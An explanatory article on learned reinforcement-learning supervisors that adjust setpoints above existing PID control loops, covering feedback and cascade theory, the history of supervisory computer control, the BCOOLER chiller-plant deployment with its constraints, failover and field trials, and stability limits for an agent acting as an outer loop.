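# Learned Controllers That Adjust Setpoints Above Existing Control Loops

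## What is a setpoint, and where does a learned supervisor sit in a plant's control system?

A setpoint is the target value, such as a temperature, a pressure or a flow, that an automatic controller is meant to hold. The number on a house thermostat is a setpoint, and a refinery has hundreds of them. In most plants, an operator, a fixed schedule or a conventional optimisation program chooses these values. In some plants, they are now chosen by a program trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions through trial and error. Such a program is a learned supervisor, or "the agent" for short. The agent changes the setpoints, and the plant's existing controllers adjust the valves and motors to meet them.

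### The feedback loop

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that the outputs stay near their setpoints. In a large building cooled by chilled water, for example, a refrigeration machine called a chiller cools water to a setpoint of 7 °C. Pumps send the water to coils in the air ducts, and it comes back several degrees warmer. A sensor on the supply pipe measures the temperature. On a hot afternoon, the returning water warms up and the supply drifts to 7.6 °C. The controller needs only the 0.6 °C gap, not a weather forecast, and raises the speed of the chiller's compressor until the gap closes. This is a feedback loop because the measured temperature changes the compressor speed, which in turn changes the temperature.

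Most industrial loops of this sort use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe its three terms, which with a separate gain for each come to:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the command to the actuator (the compressor, in the example) and $e$ is the error, which for a cooling loop is the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set the strength of each response, and tuning the controller means choosing these gains.

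Proportional control alone leaves some error, because the compressor runs faster only while an error remains. A disturbance that would shift the temperature by $\Delta$ without control leaves a permanent offset of $\Delta/(1+KK_p)$, where $K$ is the change in temperature that one unit of actuator command produces. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heated room with $KK_p = 8$ and lowered the outdoor temperature by 3 °C. Proportional control left the room 0.33 °C off target, which is $3/(1+8)$. Adding the integral term removed the offset and limited the largest deviation to about 0.19 °C, and adding the derivative term reduced that deviation to 0.13 °C. With a plain on/off thermostat, the temperature in the same room swung through about 1.7 °C. Building engineers still usually leave the derivative term off because heating and cooling systems respond slowly and the extra term complicates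 tuning, so many loops called PID are really PI loops.

When the error persists while the actuator is at its limit, the integral term keeps growing, and the controller overshoots badly once conditions allow it to catch up. This is called windup. In another of the review's simulations, a heating loop stayed active through a night when the plant was off, and the room overshot by more than 6 °C after the restart. A standard correction, which stops the integral term from growing while the actuator is at its limit, kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C. A setpoint that the equipment cannot reach also leaves the actuator at its limit with a persistent error, so a poor choice of setpoint can cause windup.

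### Layers and time scales

The loop holds 7 °C, but a higher layer of the control system determines whether 7 °C is a good choice.

| Layer | What it determines | Usual time scale | In the chilled-water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time economic optimisation | The most profitable operating point | Hours to days | Often absent |
| Supervisory control, sometimes MPC | Setpoints for the loops below | Minutes | Supply temperature, e.g. 7 °C |
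| Regulatory layer (PID loops) | Commands to actuators | Seconds | Compressor speed |
| Actuators | Physical flows and speeds | Continuous | Compressor, pumps, valves |

The optimiser at the top uses a model of the plant in steady operation. Skogestad writes its objective as a cost to minimise, $J = p_F F - p_P P + p_Q Q$, which is the price of the raw material times its flow, minus the value of the products, plus the cost of energy. The middle layer often uses model predictive control (MPC). *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes an MPC controller as taking the current state of the plant, predicting the next several steps with a model, and searching for the sequence of moves that keeps the predicted values closest to their targets without breaking any limit. The controller applies only the first move, then measures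 again and solves the problem again.

Real plants often don't match the table. Skogestad notes that industrial plants usually have no optimisation layer, so people make the economic choices by hand or engineers build them into the control layer. If a plant has an MPC controller, it usually sits above the PID loops and sends them setpoints. A learned supervisor can replace the MPC controller, sit above it and choose its targets, or choose setpoints that operators previously chose by habit. The incumbent controller is whatever chose the setpoints before the learned supervisor was installed and can take over from it again.

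Suppose that the agent in the chilled-water plant picks a new supply temperature every five minutes, and that the engineers permit any value from 5 to 11 °C. Whether five minutes is long enough depends on the loop underneath. A simple loop completes about 63% of a setpoint change in one time constant and 98.2% in four, and Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should be at least four times slower than the one below it, and preferably ten. A short calculation gives the same minimum. If two simple loops, one inside the other, have time constants $\tau_1$ (slow) and $\tau_2$ (fast), their joint behaviour follows the roots of

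$$\tau_1\tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0,$$

and these roots are real only if $\tau_1 \ge 4\tau_2$. Below that ratio they are complex, which means that the two layers set up an oscillation between them. If the chilled-water loop has a time constant of one minute, the water has made 99.3% of its move by the time of the next decision. With a time constant of three minutes it has made only 81%, and the agent's next choice rests on readings from water that is still changing temperature.

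A safety shutdown system is separate from all these layers and stops the equipment when a physical quantity crosses a hard limit. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) keeps this separation in a simulated chemical plant. PI loops act every 36 seconds, with a supervisory layer above them, and interlocks halt the plant if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, regardless of the setpoints.

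### Reinforcement learning and where it can attach

Reinforcement learning describes a decision problem with four terms. The state is what the agent observes: in the example, the outdoor temperature, the building's cooling load, the supply and return temperatures and perhaps the price of electricity. The action is what it chooses, here a setpoint between 5 and 11 °C. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as the electricity used over the last five minutes with a minus sign in front, less a penalty if rooms become too warm. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

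$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, typically just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For safety, as Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) note in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, engineers typically train such agents on a simulation and not on the plant itself. The quality of the policy then depends heavily on the quality of the simulation.

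Choosing setpoints may not require reinforcement learning. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, point out that when a plant settles much faster than prices and demand change, each setpoint is a separate problem that simpler optimisation methods can solve. Reinforcement learning becomes necessary when the plant settles at a speed similar to that of changes in prices and demand, so that a decision now alters the options later. This is the case for a building that can store cooling in its walls before an hour of high prices, but it may not be for a chiller that only has to meet the present load.

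The survey's mathematical statement of the problem also separates two easily confused kinds of limit, one on the agent's action and one on the plant's state. The action $u_t$ must belong to a permitted set, while the state must stay inside a safe region with a probability of at least $1-\delta_t$. The range of 5 to 11 °C is an action limit, and one line of code enforces it by changing a request for 13 °C to 11 °C. The requirement that the supply water stay below 12 °C is a state limit. Whether the plant meets it depends on the chiller, the weather and the loop, as well as on the setpoint the agent picked.

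Besides agents that choose setpoints, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe agents that tune an existing loop and agents that replace it. In the chilled-water plant, a tuning agent would leave the setpoint at 7 °C and adjust $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ instead. Poor gains can make the water temperature oscillate around the right value, whereas a poor setpoint holds it steadily at the wrong one. Good tuning can improve tracking. In Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues' simulated reactor, a neural network that continually reset the gains of a built-in PID controller followed setpoint changes better than either fixed gains or a network that commanded the actuator directly. An agent that replaces the loop sets the compressor speed itself. It has the most freedom of the three, with no PID controller between its output and the machine.

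The review treats combinations with MPC as a further class, though some of these are still supervisors. In one such design, a learned agent sets an economic schedule and an MPC controller underneath carries it out within the plant's constraints.

### Supervisory control before machine learning

Engineers had worked out most of this arrangement by 1959. In *How To Plan Computer Control*, Montgomery Phister (1959), director of engineering at the company that made the RW-300 control computer, argued that computers should adjust the setpoints of ordinary pneumatic controllers. He reasoned that the controllers compensate for very rapid changes, and that the plant can go back to conventional control when an instrument or the computer fails. The computer would sample the process at intervals of two minutes to an hour. If it suddenly failed, extra devices would hold every setpoint at its current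 value and the operator would take over. Phister expected this to happen perhaps once every couple of months, and concluded that operators would need continued training for a job they rarely did.

Two months later, Texaco began using an RW-300 to control a polymerisation unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, calls it the first industrial control system to use a digital computer. It took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Nine of these adjusted setpoints and five drove the reactor feed valves directly, so the system combined supervisory and direct control.

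Other engineers kept a person between the computer and the controllers. In 1956 DuPont and the computer maker Burroughs linked a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia, which calculated yields and losses from about ten measurements. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (Freilich, 1959) describes two ways to use such calculations. The operator could read the results and reset the controllers by hand, or the computer could change the setpoints itself. With manual resetting, a computer failure left the plant no worse off than before it had a computer. Operators of learned supervisors face the same choice between advisory mode, in which a person enters each recommended setpoint, and closed-loop mode, in which the agent's setpoints take effect without individual approval.

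The rival idea was direct digital control, in which one computer replaces the individual controllers and commands the valves. Monsanto tried it on an ethylene unit in Texas City for three months from March 1962. That November, Imperial Chemical Industries started a 98-loop system at a soda ash plant in Fleetwood, England, and ran it for three years. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, reported that all ten of Monsanto's loops responded at least as well as they had under analogue controllers, and most responded more smoothly and quickly. But a computer failure could stop the whole process, whereas the failure of an analogue controller affected only one loop. Prospective users wanted 99.95% availability, or about four hours of downtime a year, which required computers roughly ten times more reliable than those available. Many early installations therefore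 kept analogue controllers for the critical loops and switched to them automatically if the computer missed an update. Bennett adds that instrument makers strongly promoted this precaution because it preserved their market.

Computers did become reliable enough, and today the PID loops and the supervisory layer often run in the same digital control system. The original argument for the supervisory arrangement was mainly that the computer might stop, and holding the last setpoint handles that failure reasonably well. A learned agent can also fail while it is still running, by choosing a bad setpoint in a situation its training did not cover. Unlike the programs of 1959, its neural network contains no process equations that an engineer can check.

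This arrangement removes only some of the risk. In the chilled-water plant, the agent cannot stop the compressor or make it speed up and slow down from second to second, but it can hold the supply at 11 °C, well within its permitted range, through a humid afternoon while the coils fail to dry the air. The plant also gives up some benefit. On a cool night, the cheapest safe temperature may be 12 °C, which the agent is not allowed to choose. When the electricity price jumps for a few minutes, the best response may be to slow the compressor at once, but the agent can do this only indirectly, through a temperature target that it may change once every five minutes.

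## How does a deployed agent choose setpoints, step by step?

BCOOLER is the best-documented early case of a learned supervisor in working plants. DeepMind and Google developed it and ran it with Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building controls, on two commercial chiller plants. One plant cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other cools a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in enough detail to follow one of its decisions from the sensors to the machines.

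The existing controller at both sites was a set of hand-written rules, which building engineers call a sequence of operations, that switch equipment on and off and give the PID loops their setpoints. BCOOLER takes over these tasks and leaves the PID loops in place. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the same arrangement.

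### What the agent observes and what it can change

Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flows and which machines are running. Engineers chose these as the most relevant of the 176 the plant supplied. If a reading is briefly missing, the system uses an earlier one. The agent then has about a minute to choose setpoints, so that it acts on fresh readings.

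Its output is a list of twelve values. At one of the two sites, they had these ranges:

| Setpoint or equipment choice | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature leaving each of three chillers (three setpoints) | 40–52 °F (4.4–11.1 °C) |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100 °F (4.4–37.8 °C) |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute (44–341 litres per second) |
| Pressure difference across the chilled-water circuit | 12.5–20 psi (86–138 kPa) |
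| Water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F (5.6–11.1 °C) |
| Chillers running | 0–3 |
| Chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 |

Condenser water carries heat from the chillers to outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation cools the water. In free cooling, which works only in cold weather, the plant cools the building's water without running the compressors.

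Luo and colleagues wrote rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to choose how many chillers BCOOLER runs, and left the rest of its twelve choices to neural networks. They did this because one constraint forbids a chiller from switching on or off more than once every two hours. The agent should turn a chiller off only if the others can carry the load for that long, and the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead.

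### The optimisation problem

Luo and colleagues write the agent's task as a constrained version of the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y \;\text{ for all } t,\qquad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c})\le u.$$

The reward $r_t$ is the negative of the energy that the chiller plant uses in five minutes. The first constraint keeps the action $a_t$, the list of twelve values, between the bounds $x$ and $y$. The second sets a limit $u$ on $c_s$, a function of the plant's measured state, which might be the highest reading of a water-temperature sensor up to the horizon $T_c$.

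In practice, the agent sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 and looks 15 minutes ahead, which simplifies the problem to minimising the average power over the next three time steps. One reason Luo and colleagues give for the fixed horizon is that facility managers understand it more easily than discounting.

BCOOLER trains networks to predict the results of an action, then searches for a good action. Many reinforcement learning systems instead train a network to output an action directly, but BCOOLER does not, because it is hard to build a single network whose output always satisfies dozens of interacting constraints. Each BCOOLER network takes 62 inputs, the 50 measurements and the 12 proposed values, and gives 25 outputs. One output is the predicted average power over the next 15 minutes, and each of the other 24 is the predicted highest or lowest value of a constrained measurement.

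Ten such networks form an ensemble. They share the same structure and training records, but each starts from different random weights and receives the records in a different order. Their predictions tend to agree for situations that are common in the records and diverge for rare ones, so the standard deviation of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

The system retrains the networks every day with the latest data. The networks learn how the plant performs under the current way of choosing setpoints, and the system then searches for setpoints that would perform better. This cycle of evaluation and improvement makes BCOOLER a form of reinforcement learning, although its 15-minute horizon allows little planning.

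### Learning what a setpoint does

BCOOLER's developers had up to a year of operating data collected under the rules, but it was poor training data. Because the rules were fixed, many setpoints hardly ever changed. Early versions of the network predicted energy use accurately from the weather and the load without using the setpoints. Such a network is useless for choosing between setpoints, however small its average error.

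To detect the problem, the engineers took a recorded situation, changed one value and checked whether the predicted energy moved as it should. In one test, they raised and lowered a chiller setpoint of 42 °F by half a degree. They built a few dozen such relationships from expert knowledge and past data, and decided whether to deploy new models based mainly on these tests, even when the ordinary prediction error got worse.

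Restricting the inputs for each prediction helped, but the networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected total energy use. The engineers then trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER controlled the plant, although they had about ten times as much from periods when the rules did. A day of control yields about 300 examples, and a month about 10,000. The agent therefore had to vary its setpoints on the live plant to learn their effects.

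### One decision

The search starts with a list of candidate actions. Four values for each of the seven continuous setpoints, combined with every choice of equipment in the table, would give about seven million candidates. The program builds each candidate one value at a time and discards combinations as soon as they break an action constraint, which leaves roughly 100,000. If more remain, it keeps a random selection of about that size. Most candidates are close to the current setpoints and a few are further away, but none exceeds the largest permitted step, which acts as a rate limit on each decision.

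The ten networks then evaluate every candidate. For each constrained measurement, the program calculates the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the ten predictions, and it keeps the candidate only if

$$\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le u.$$

BCOOLER uses $\alpha=1$, so the predicted value must be at least one standard deviation below an upper limit or above a lower limit.

The agent usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted power. This penalizes uncertain predictions. In 5% of decisions, the agent explores instead. It gives each remaining candidate the score $-\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, which favours uncertain predictions, and draws one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\times\text{score}}$, where $\beta=0.01$.

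Suppose that the supply water must stay at or below 7.2 °C for the next 15 minutes and that only three candidates remain. The numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | Mean plus one standard deviation | Result of filter | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 ± 0.1 °C | 7.1 °C | Kept | 400 ± 10 kW |
| B | 7.0 ± 0.3 °C | 7.3 °C | Removed | 370 ± 10 kW |
| C | 6.8 ± 0.2 °C | 7.0 °C | Kept | 390 ± 30 kW |

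The agent rejects candidate B because the networks' predictions of its temperature differ too much, even though B would use the least power and has the same mean temperature as A. Between the other two, the agent normally picks A, because 400 + 10 is less than 390 + 30. When it explores, the scores are −390 for A and −360 for C, and it picks C about 57% of the time. The next day's training data then include the result, so the networks have more evidence for predicting what C does.

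Exploration also uses the filtered list, so the agent never tries a setpoint that it predicts will break a limit. Over a full day of control, 5% is about 14 decisions.

The margin of one standard deviation is modest. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a candidate exactly at the edge of the filter would still exceed the limit about 16% of the time. The ensemble's predictions can also agree closely and still be wrong, because all ten networks learn from the same records. If those records contain no heatwave, the networks may agree on a temperature that the plant will not hold during one.

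### Two kinds of constraint

The facility managers, Trane and the developers drew up 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. The program can guarantee an action constraint, such as a 42 °F cap on a chiller's setpoint, even if the networks' predictions are wrong, because it discards any candidate above 42 °F before the networks evaluate it.

The program cannot guarantee that it will meet a measurement constraint, such as a maximum of 45 °F for the supply water, because the filter works only if the predictions are right. Predicting was hard because the older records became less representative as mineral deposits gradually made chillers less efficient, sensors drifted, and engineers several times modified the software that passed the agent's commands to the equipment.

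The managers could tolerate small violations of the measurement constraints. In principle, the agent could have used a penalty to weigh those violations against energy use, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get managers to put numbers on the penalties. Managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. In one trial, BCOOLER met the measurement constraints most of the time, about as often as the rules did.

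### From recommendation to equipment, and back

The chosen setpoints go to the building management system, the plant's own control computer. That system runs a separate set of safety checks and can modify a setpoint before passing it on. These checks still run if BCOOLER's list of constraints contains an error.

The rules control the plant by default. BCOOLER can send recommendations at any time, but the plant acts on them only after an operator flips a switch. Control returns to the rules automatically if a constraint is violated by more than the tolerable amount, or if the agent fails to produce an action, either because of a software bug or because the constraints conflict and rule out every candidate. The developers or the provider of the building management system could also disable BCOOLER if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before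 the agent could resume.

One automatic trigger hands control to the rules when no candidate setpoint meets the constraints, before a bad setpoint reaches the plant. The other does so when a measurement violates a constraint, by which time the water is already too warm and the rules have to correct it. Both also helped with debugging, because empty candidate lists revealed constraints that were too tight and some unexpected handovers led the engineers to faulty sensor data.

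BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles the one that Google had already used to cool its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the earlier system began in 2016 in advisory mode. Operators learned from its recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort, and by 2018 the agent was running in closed-loop mode. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

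1. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints.
2. Automatic failover to a neutral state if a violation occurs.
3. Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes.
4. Two-layer verification, in which the agent's software checks each action against the operators' constraints and the local control system checks it again against its own.
5. Constant communication between the cloud-based agent and the plant.
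6. Uncertainty estimation, which eliminates actions with low confidence.
7. Rules and heuristics as a backup when the agent is not in control.
8. Human override, which supersedes any action of the agent.

Google also kept the agent within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, at some cost in energy savings.

Verification, uncertainty estimation and the operating range act before a setpoint reaches the equipment. Most of the other mechanisms respond after something has gone wrong, and they depend on rules that can still run the plant. The transfer to those rules needs to be smooth because the agent may have moved several setpoints far from the values the rules would set, and changing them all at once would disturb every loop below.

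*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts BCOOLER as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning in a working system, but not Google's data-centre agent, because no public primary source establishes that Google's agent was more than predictive control. The difference may be small, since both systems predict the results of many candidate actions and choose the best one that meets their constraints.

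### The trial

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER against the rules at each site for three months, alternating the two controllers daily. Cooling demand follows a weekly cycle, but because a week has an odd number of days, each controller covered every day of the week once every two weeks. To correct for the remaining differences in conditions, they compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, then averaged the differences between the controllers, weighted by how much time the plant spent in each set of conditions.

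Statisticians call this design a switchback experiment. Its main weakness is that one controller leaves the plant in a state that affects the other's results. If BCOOLER let the water warm up just before midnight, the rule-based controller would have to use energy to cool it again, and BCOOLER would look better than it was. Luo and colleagues therefore removed the two hours of data after each handover, about 8% of the total.

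Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, show mathematically why it is worth discarding data after each switch. In their model, the influence of an earlier action fades exponentially, as $e^{-\Delta t/t_{\mathrm{mix}}}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time since the action and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ sets how slowly the influence fades. If the analyst keeps all the data, the error of the estimate shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/3}$ as the length of the experiment $T$ grows, so halving the error takes an experiment at least eight times as long. Discarding a suitable period after each switch brings the rate close to $T^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes an experiment only a little more than four times as long.

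Whether two hours is a suitable period depends on $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$. If $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is 30 minutes, which is plausible for the water circuits, only about 2% of the influence remains after two hours. If it is three hours, as it might be for heat stored in thick walls, about half remains. Some carryover from the building itself may therefore have remained after the cut.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat infers that the university saved 9% and the mixed-use complex 13%, because Luo and colleagues give the figures in the same order as they introduce the sites. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers' compressors by supplying them with colder condenser water. BCOOLER adjusted the target temperature for that water to the conditions, while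 the rules kept it fixed.

The saving over a full year could be higher or lower than in the trials. Engineers had tuned the existing rules beforehand, so an ordinary plant might have gained more. But the agent saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near capacity and there is little to optimise, and each trial took place in a season of changing temperatures, not over a whole year. Researchers also could not tell from the trials how much each part of BCOOLER contributed, or how much each safeguard reduced performance, because every variant would have needed its own long run on the plant. Rawat describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. Trane still advertises a product of this general type, an optional "AI Control" layer that adjusts the setpoints of its chiller-plant controller (Trane, 2026).

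The trial was possible only because the agent was easy to remove. The rules remained ready to run, so the plant could return to them every other day. A building owner who replaces a chiller can't alternate between the old and new ones this way, and usually has to compare energy use before and after the change. If a tenant moves out in the meantime, the drop in demand looks like savings from the new chiller.

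*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* measures the advantage of switching between old and new controls, using two years of hourly energy data from 639 commercial buildings. The researchers added the simulated effect of a new rule for the chilled-water temperature, so they knew the true saving. Choosing at random each day between the old and new control gave more accurate estimates than a before-and-after comparison, with a median improvement of 74%, and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104.

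Another option is to compare the agent with a simulation of the old controller, but the simulation's errors can be as large as the saving. Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, note that even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15% or more. They reviewed field trials of supervisory heating and cooling control in homes, and nearly all the trials used MPC. Among trials that controlled a whole building, the average saving was 15% when researchers measured the old controller's performance and 26% when they simulated it. Each average rests on only four studies, so differences in climate and equipment may explain part of the gap.

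Gamble and Gao report that Google's data-centre agent improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later, relative to the historical baseline. No incumbent controller ran alongside the agent, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement had other causes, or conclude from the 30% figure that the agent was better than BCOOLER.

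## Which dangers does the existing loop absorb, and which pass through it?

The PID loops under an agent such as BCOOLER correct many errors before the agent takes its next reading, but they track a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one.

### Disturbances

In a cascade, one controller sets the target of another. Engineers used cascades long before learned agents existed, and Skogestad quotes a 1967 account of their advantages by the control engineer Shinskey. The inner loop corrects disturbances before they affect the outer variable, and it shortens the lag between the outer controller's action and the plant's response. It also compensates for equipment whose effect varies, such as a valve that passes little water in the first half of its travel and a lot in the second. The outer controller can also specify an exact flow of material or energy.

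An agent above a working loop therefore has a simpler plant to learn. When it sets 7 °C, the loop delivers 7 °C, whatever the shape of the valve. The variation still changes the loop's speed. In one of Skogestad's examples, a 50% higher process gain cut the loop's time constant from 4 seconds to 2.67.

A short calculation for the chilled-water plant shows how the loop cancels a constant disturbance. Let $T$ be the supply temperature, $r$ its setpoint, and $T_d$ the temperature the water would have without cooling, which depends on the building's load. A first-order model of the plant with a PI controller is

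$$\tau\frac{dT}{dt} = T_d - T - b\,u,\qquad u = K_p e + K_i\int e\,dt,\qquad e = T - r.$$

The compressor command $u$ runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full output), and $b$ is the number of degrees by which full output cools the water. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives, for constant $T_d$ and $r$,

$$\tau\,\ddot e + (1+bK_p)\,\dot e + bK_i\,e = 0.$$

The disturbance $T_d$ no longer appears. If the gains are positive, all the coefficients are positive and the error decays to zero, while the compressor settles at $u=(T_d-r)/b$.

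*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives a more general argument. If the command and the error both settle, the error must be zero, because a nonzero error would keep the integral growing and the command would not settle. This also holds for nonlinear plants, but it assumes that the plant settles.

Suppose the water would be at 12 °C without cooling and full output cools it by 7 °C. With a setpoint of 7 °C, the compressor settles at 71% of full output. If a higher load raises the uncooled temperature to 13 °C, the compressor settles at 86% and the supply returns to 7 °C. With $\tau$ = 4 minutes, $K_p$ = 0.5 and $K_i$ = 0.125 (invented but plausible values), the supply warms by at most 0.17 °C, about two minutes after the change. A load that keeps rising and falling partly gets through. The worst case is a cycle of about 13 minutes, which reaches the supply water at 22% of its original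 size.

If the agent stops sending setpoints, the loop keeps rejecting disturbances around the last one it received. But that setpoint can become outdated. For example, 11 °C may be suitable at midnight but too warm by noon.

### Wrong setpoints

The setpoint $r$ also drops out of the error equation. The loop therefore brings the water to 11 °C as reliably as to 7 °C, and if 11 °C is wrong, better tuning only makes the water reach the wrong temperature sooner. Action limits reduce the number of wrong setpoints the agent can choose, but the loop does not protect against those that remain.

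A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If it reads 1 °C too low, the loop holds the reading at 7 °C and the water at 8 °C. An agent that relies on the same sensor cannot detect the error until another measurement, such as room humidity, begins to drift.

### Saturation and windup

The loop can cancel a disturbance only while the compressor has output to spare. Suppose the agent can lower the setpoint to 4 °C and does so. Full output cools the 12 °C water only to 5 °C, so the compressor stays at full output with a permanent error of 1 °C. Calerga's teaching module *PID Windup* explains that saturation breaks the feedback loop. The measured temperature still changes, but the compressor's output no longer does. If the load now warms the 12 °C water to 13 °C, the supply warms by the full degree, to 6 °C. The unsaturated loop would have let through a rise of 0.17 °C for a few minutes.

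A fixed lower limit of 5 °C would not always prevent this, because the lowest temperature the chiller can reach depends on the load. On a day when the uncooled water would be at 14 °C, the chiller can cool it only to 7 °C, so a setpoint of 6 °C saturates the chiller even though the limit allows it.

Windup then makes the problem last longer. Suppose the agent lowers the setpoint from 7 to 4 °C and raises it back to 7 °C an hour later. With the gains above and no protection against windup, the compressor stays at full output for another 29 minutes, although the water is 2 °C too cold, because the negative error first has to cancel the positive error that built up during the hour. An agent that decides every five minutes makes five or six decisions in that time, and it records water at 5 °C with a setpoint of 7 °C. If it retrains on its own records every day, as BCOOLER does, it learns from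 these misleading examples.

With the standard correction for windup, the compressor slows as soon as the setpoint rises. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that the simpler, preferred remedy for equipment switched off overnight is to disable the controller until the equipment restarts.

### The agent as an outer loop

An agent that reads the results of its own setpoints and adjusts them is itself a feedback controller, and it can be unstable even if every loop below it is stable. Suppose that it adjusts the chilled-water setpoint to bring the air leaving the cooling coils to 14 °C. Let $E_n$ be the error in the air temperature at decision $n$. The agent lowers the water setpoint by $K E_n$, and once the inner loop has settled, each degree of water temperature has changed the air temperature by $g$ degrees. The next error is

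$$E_{n+1} = (1-Kg)\,E_n.$$

The error shrinks only if $1-Kg$ is between −1 and 1, so $Kg$ must be between 0 and 2. If $Kg$ is 1, the agent removes the error in one step. If $Kg$ is between 1 and 2, the agent overcorrects each time, but by less and less. If $Kg$ is above 2, each overcorrection is larger than the last.

If the measurement is one interval old, the agent corrects an error that its previous move may already have removed. The equation becomes $E_{n+1}=E_n-Kg\,E_{n-1}$, and the roots of $z^2-z+Kg=0$ determine how the error changes over time. The product of these roots is $Kg$, and the error shrinks only if $Kg$ is between 0 and 1. The table starts with the air temperature 1 °C too high and assumes, for the delayed measurement, that the previous reading was also 1 °C too high.

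| $Kg$ | Measurement | Error in °C after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Current | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 |
| 0.5 | One interval old | 1, 0.50, 0, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1.6 | Current | 1, −0.60, 0.36, −0.22, 0.13 |
| 1.6 | One interval old | 1, −0.60, −2.20, −1.24, 2.28 |
| 2.4 | Current | 1, −1.40, 1.96, −2.74, 3.84 |

An agent with $Kg=1.6$ is thus stable with current readings but unstable with readings five minutes old. The same equation arises in ecology, and *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) gives its stability limit for a delay of $k$ intervals as $2\cos\big(k\pi/(2k+1)\big)$. The limit is 1 for one interval, 0.62 for two and 0.45 for three.

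Chip factories run a correction loop of this kind when they adjust a machine's settings after each production run while measurements of earlier runs are still pending. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) derives the stability equation for such a loop. If there is no measurement delay, the equation reduces to the same limit of 2.

The limit changes if the agent picks each setpoint from the current readings instead of adding a correction to the previous one. If a reading 1 °C higher changes the setpoint by $s$ degrees, the product $sg$ must lie between −1 and 1.

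When the inner loop saturates, $g$ becomes zero because a lower setpoint no longer produces colder water. An agent that works by corrections then keeps lowering its setpoint without effect, and needs as many steps to bring it back. Skogestad describes the same problem in ordinary cascades, where the outer controller's integral winds up. The remedy is to give the outer controller the value the inner loop has actually reached instead of the requested value. A learned agent needs the same information, and preferably also a signal that the compressor is at its limit.

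### Time scales and neighbouring loops

The limits on $Kg$ assume that the inner loop settles before the agent takes its next reading. In the earlier calculation, two simple loops oscillate when the outer one is less than four times slower than the inner one. The oscillation always dies out in that idealised case, but the extra delays of a real plant can make it grow. Skogestad reports that resonance between the layers typically begins at a time-scale ratio of three or less.

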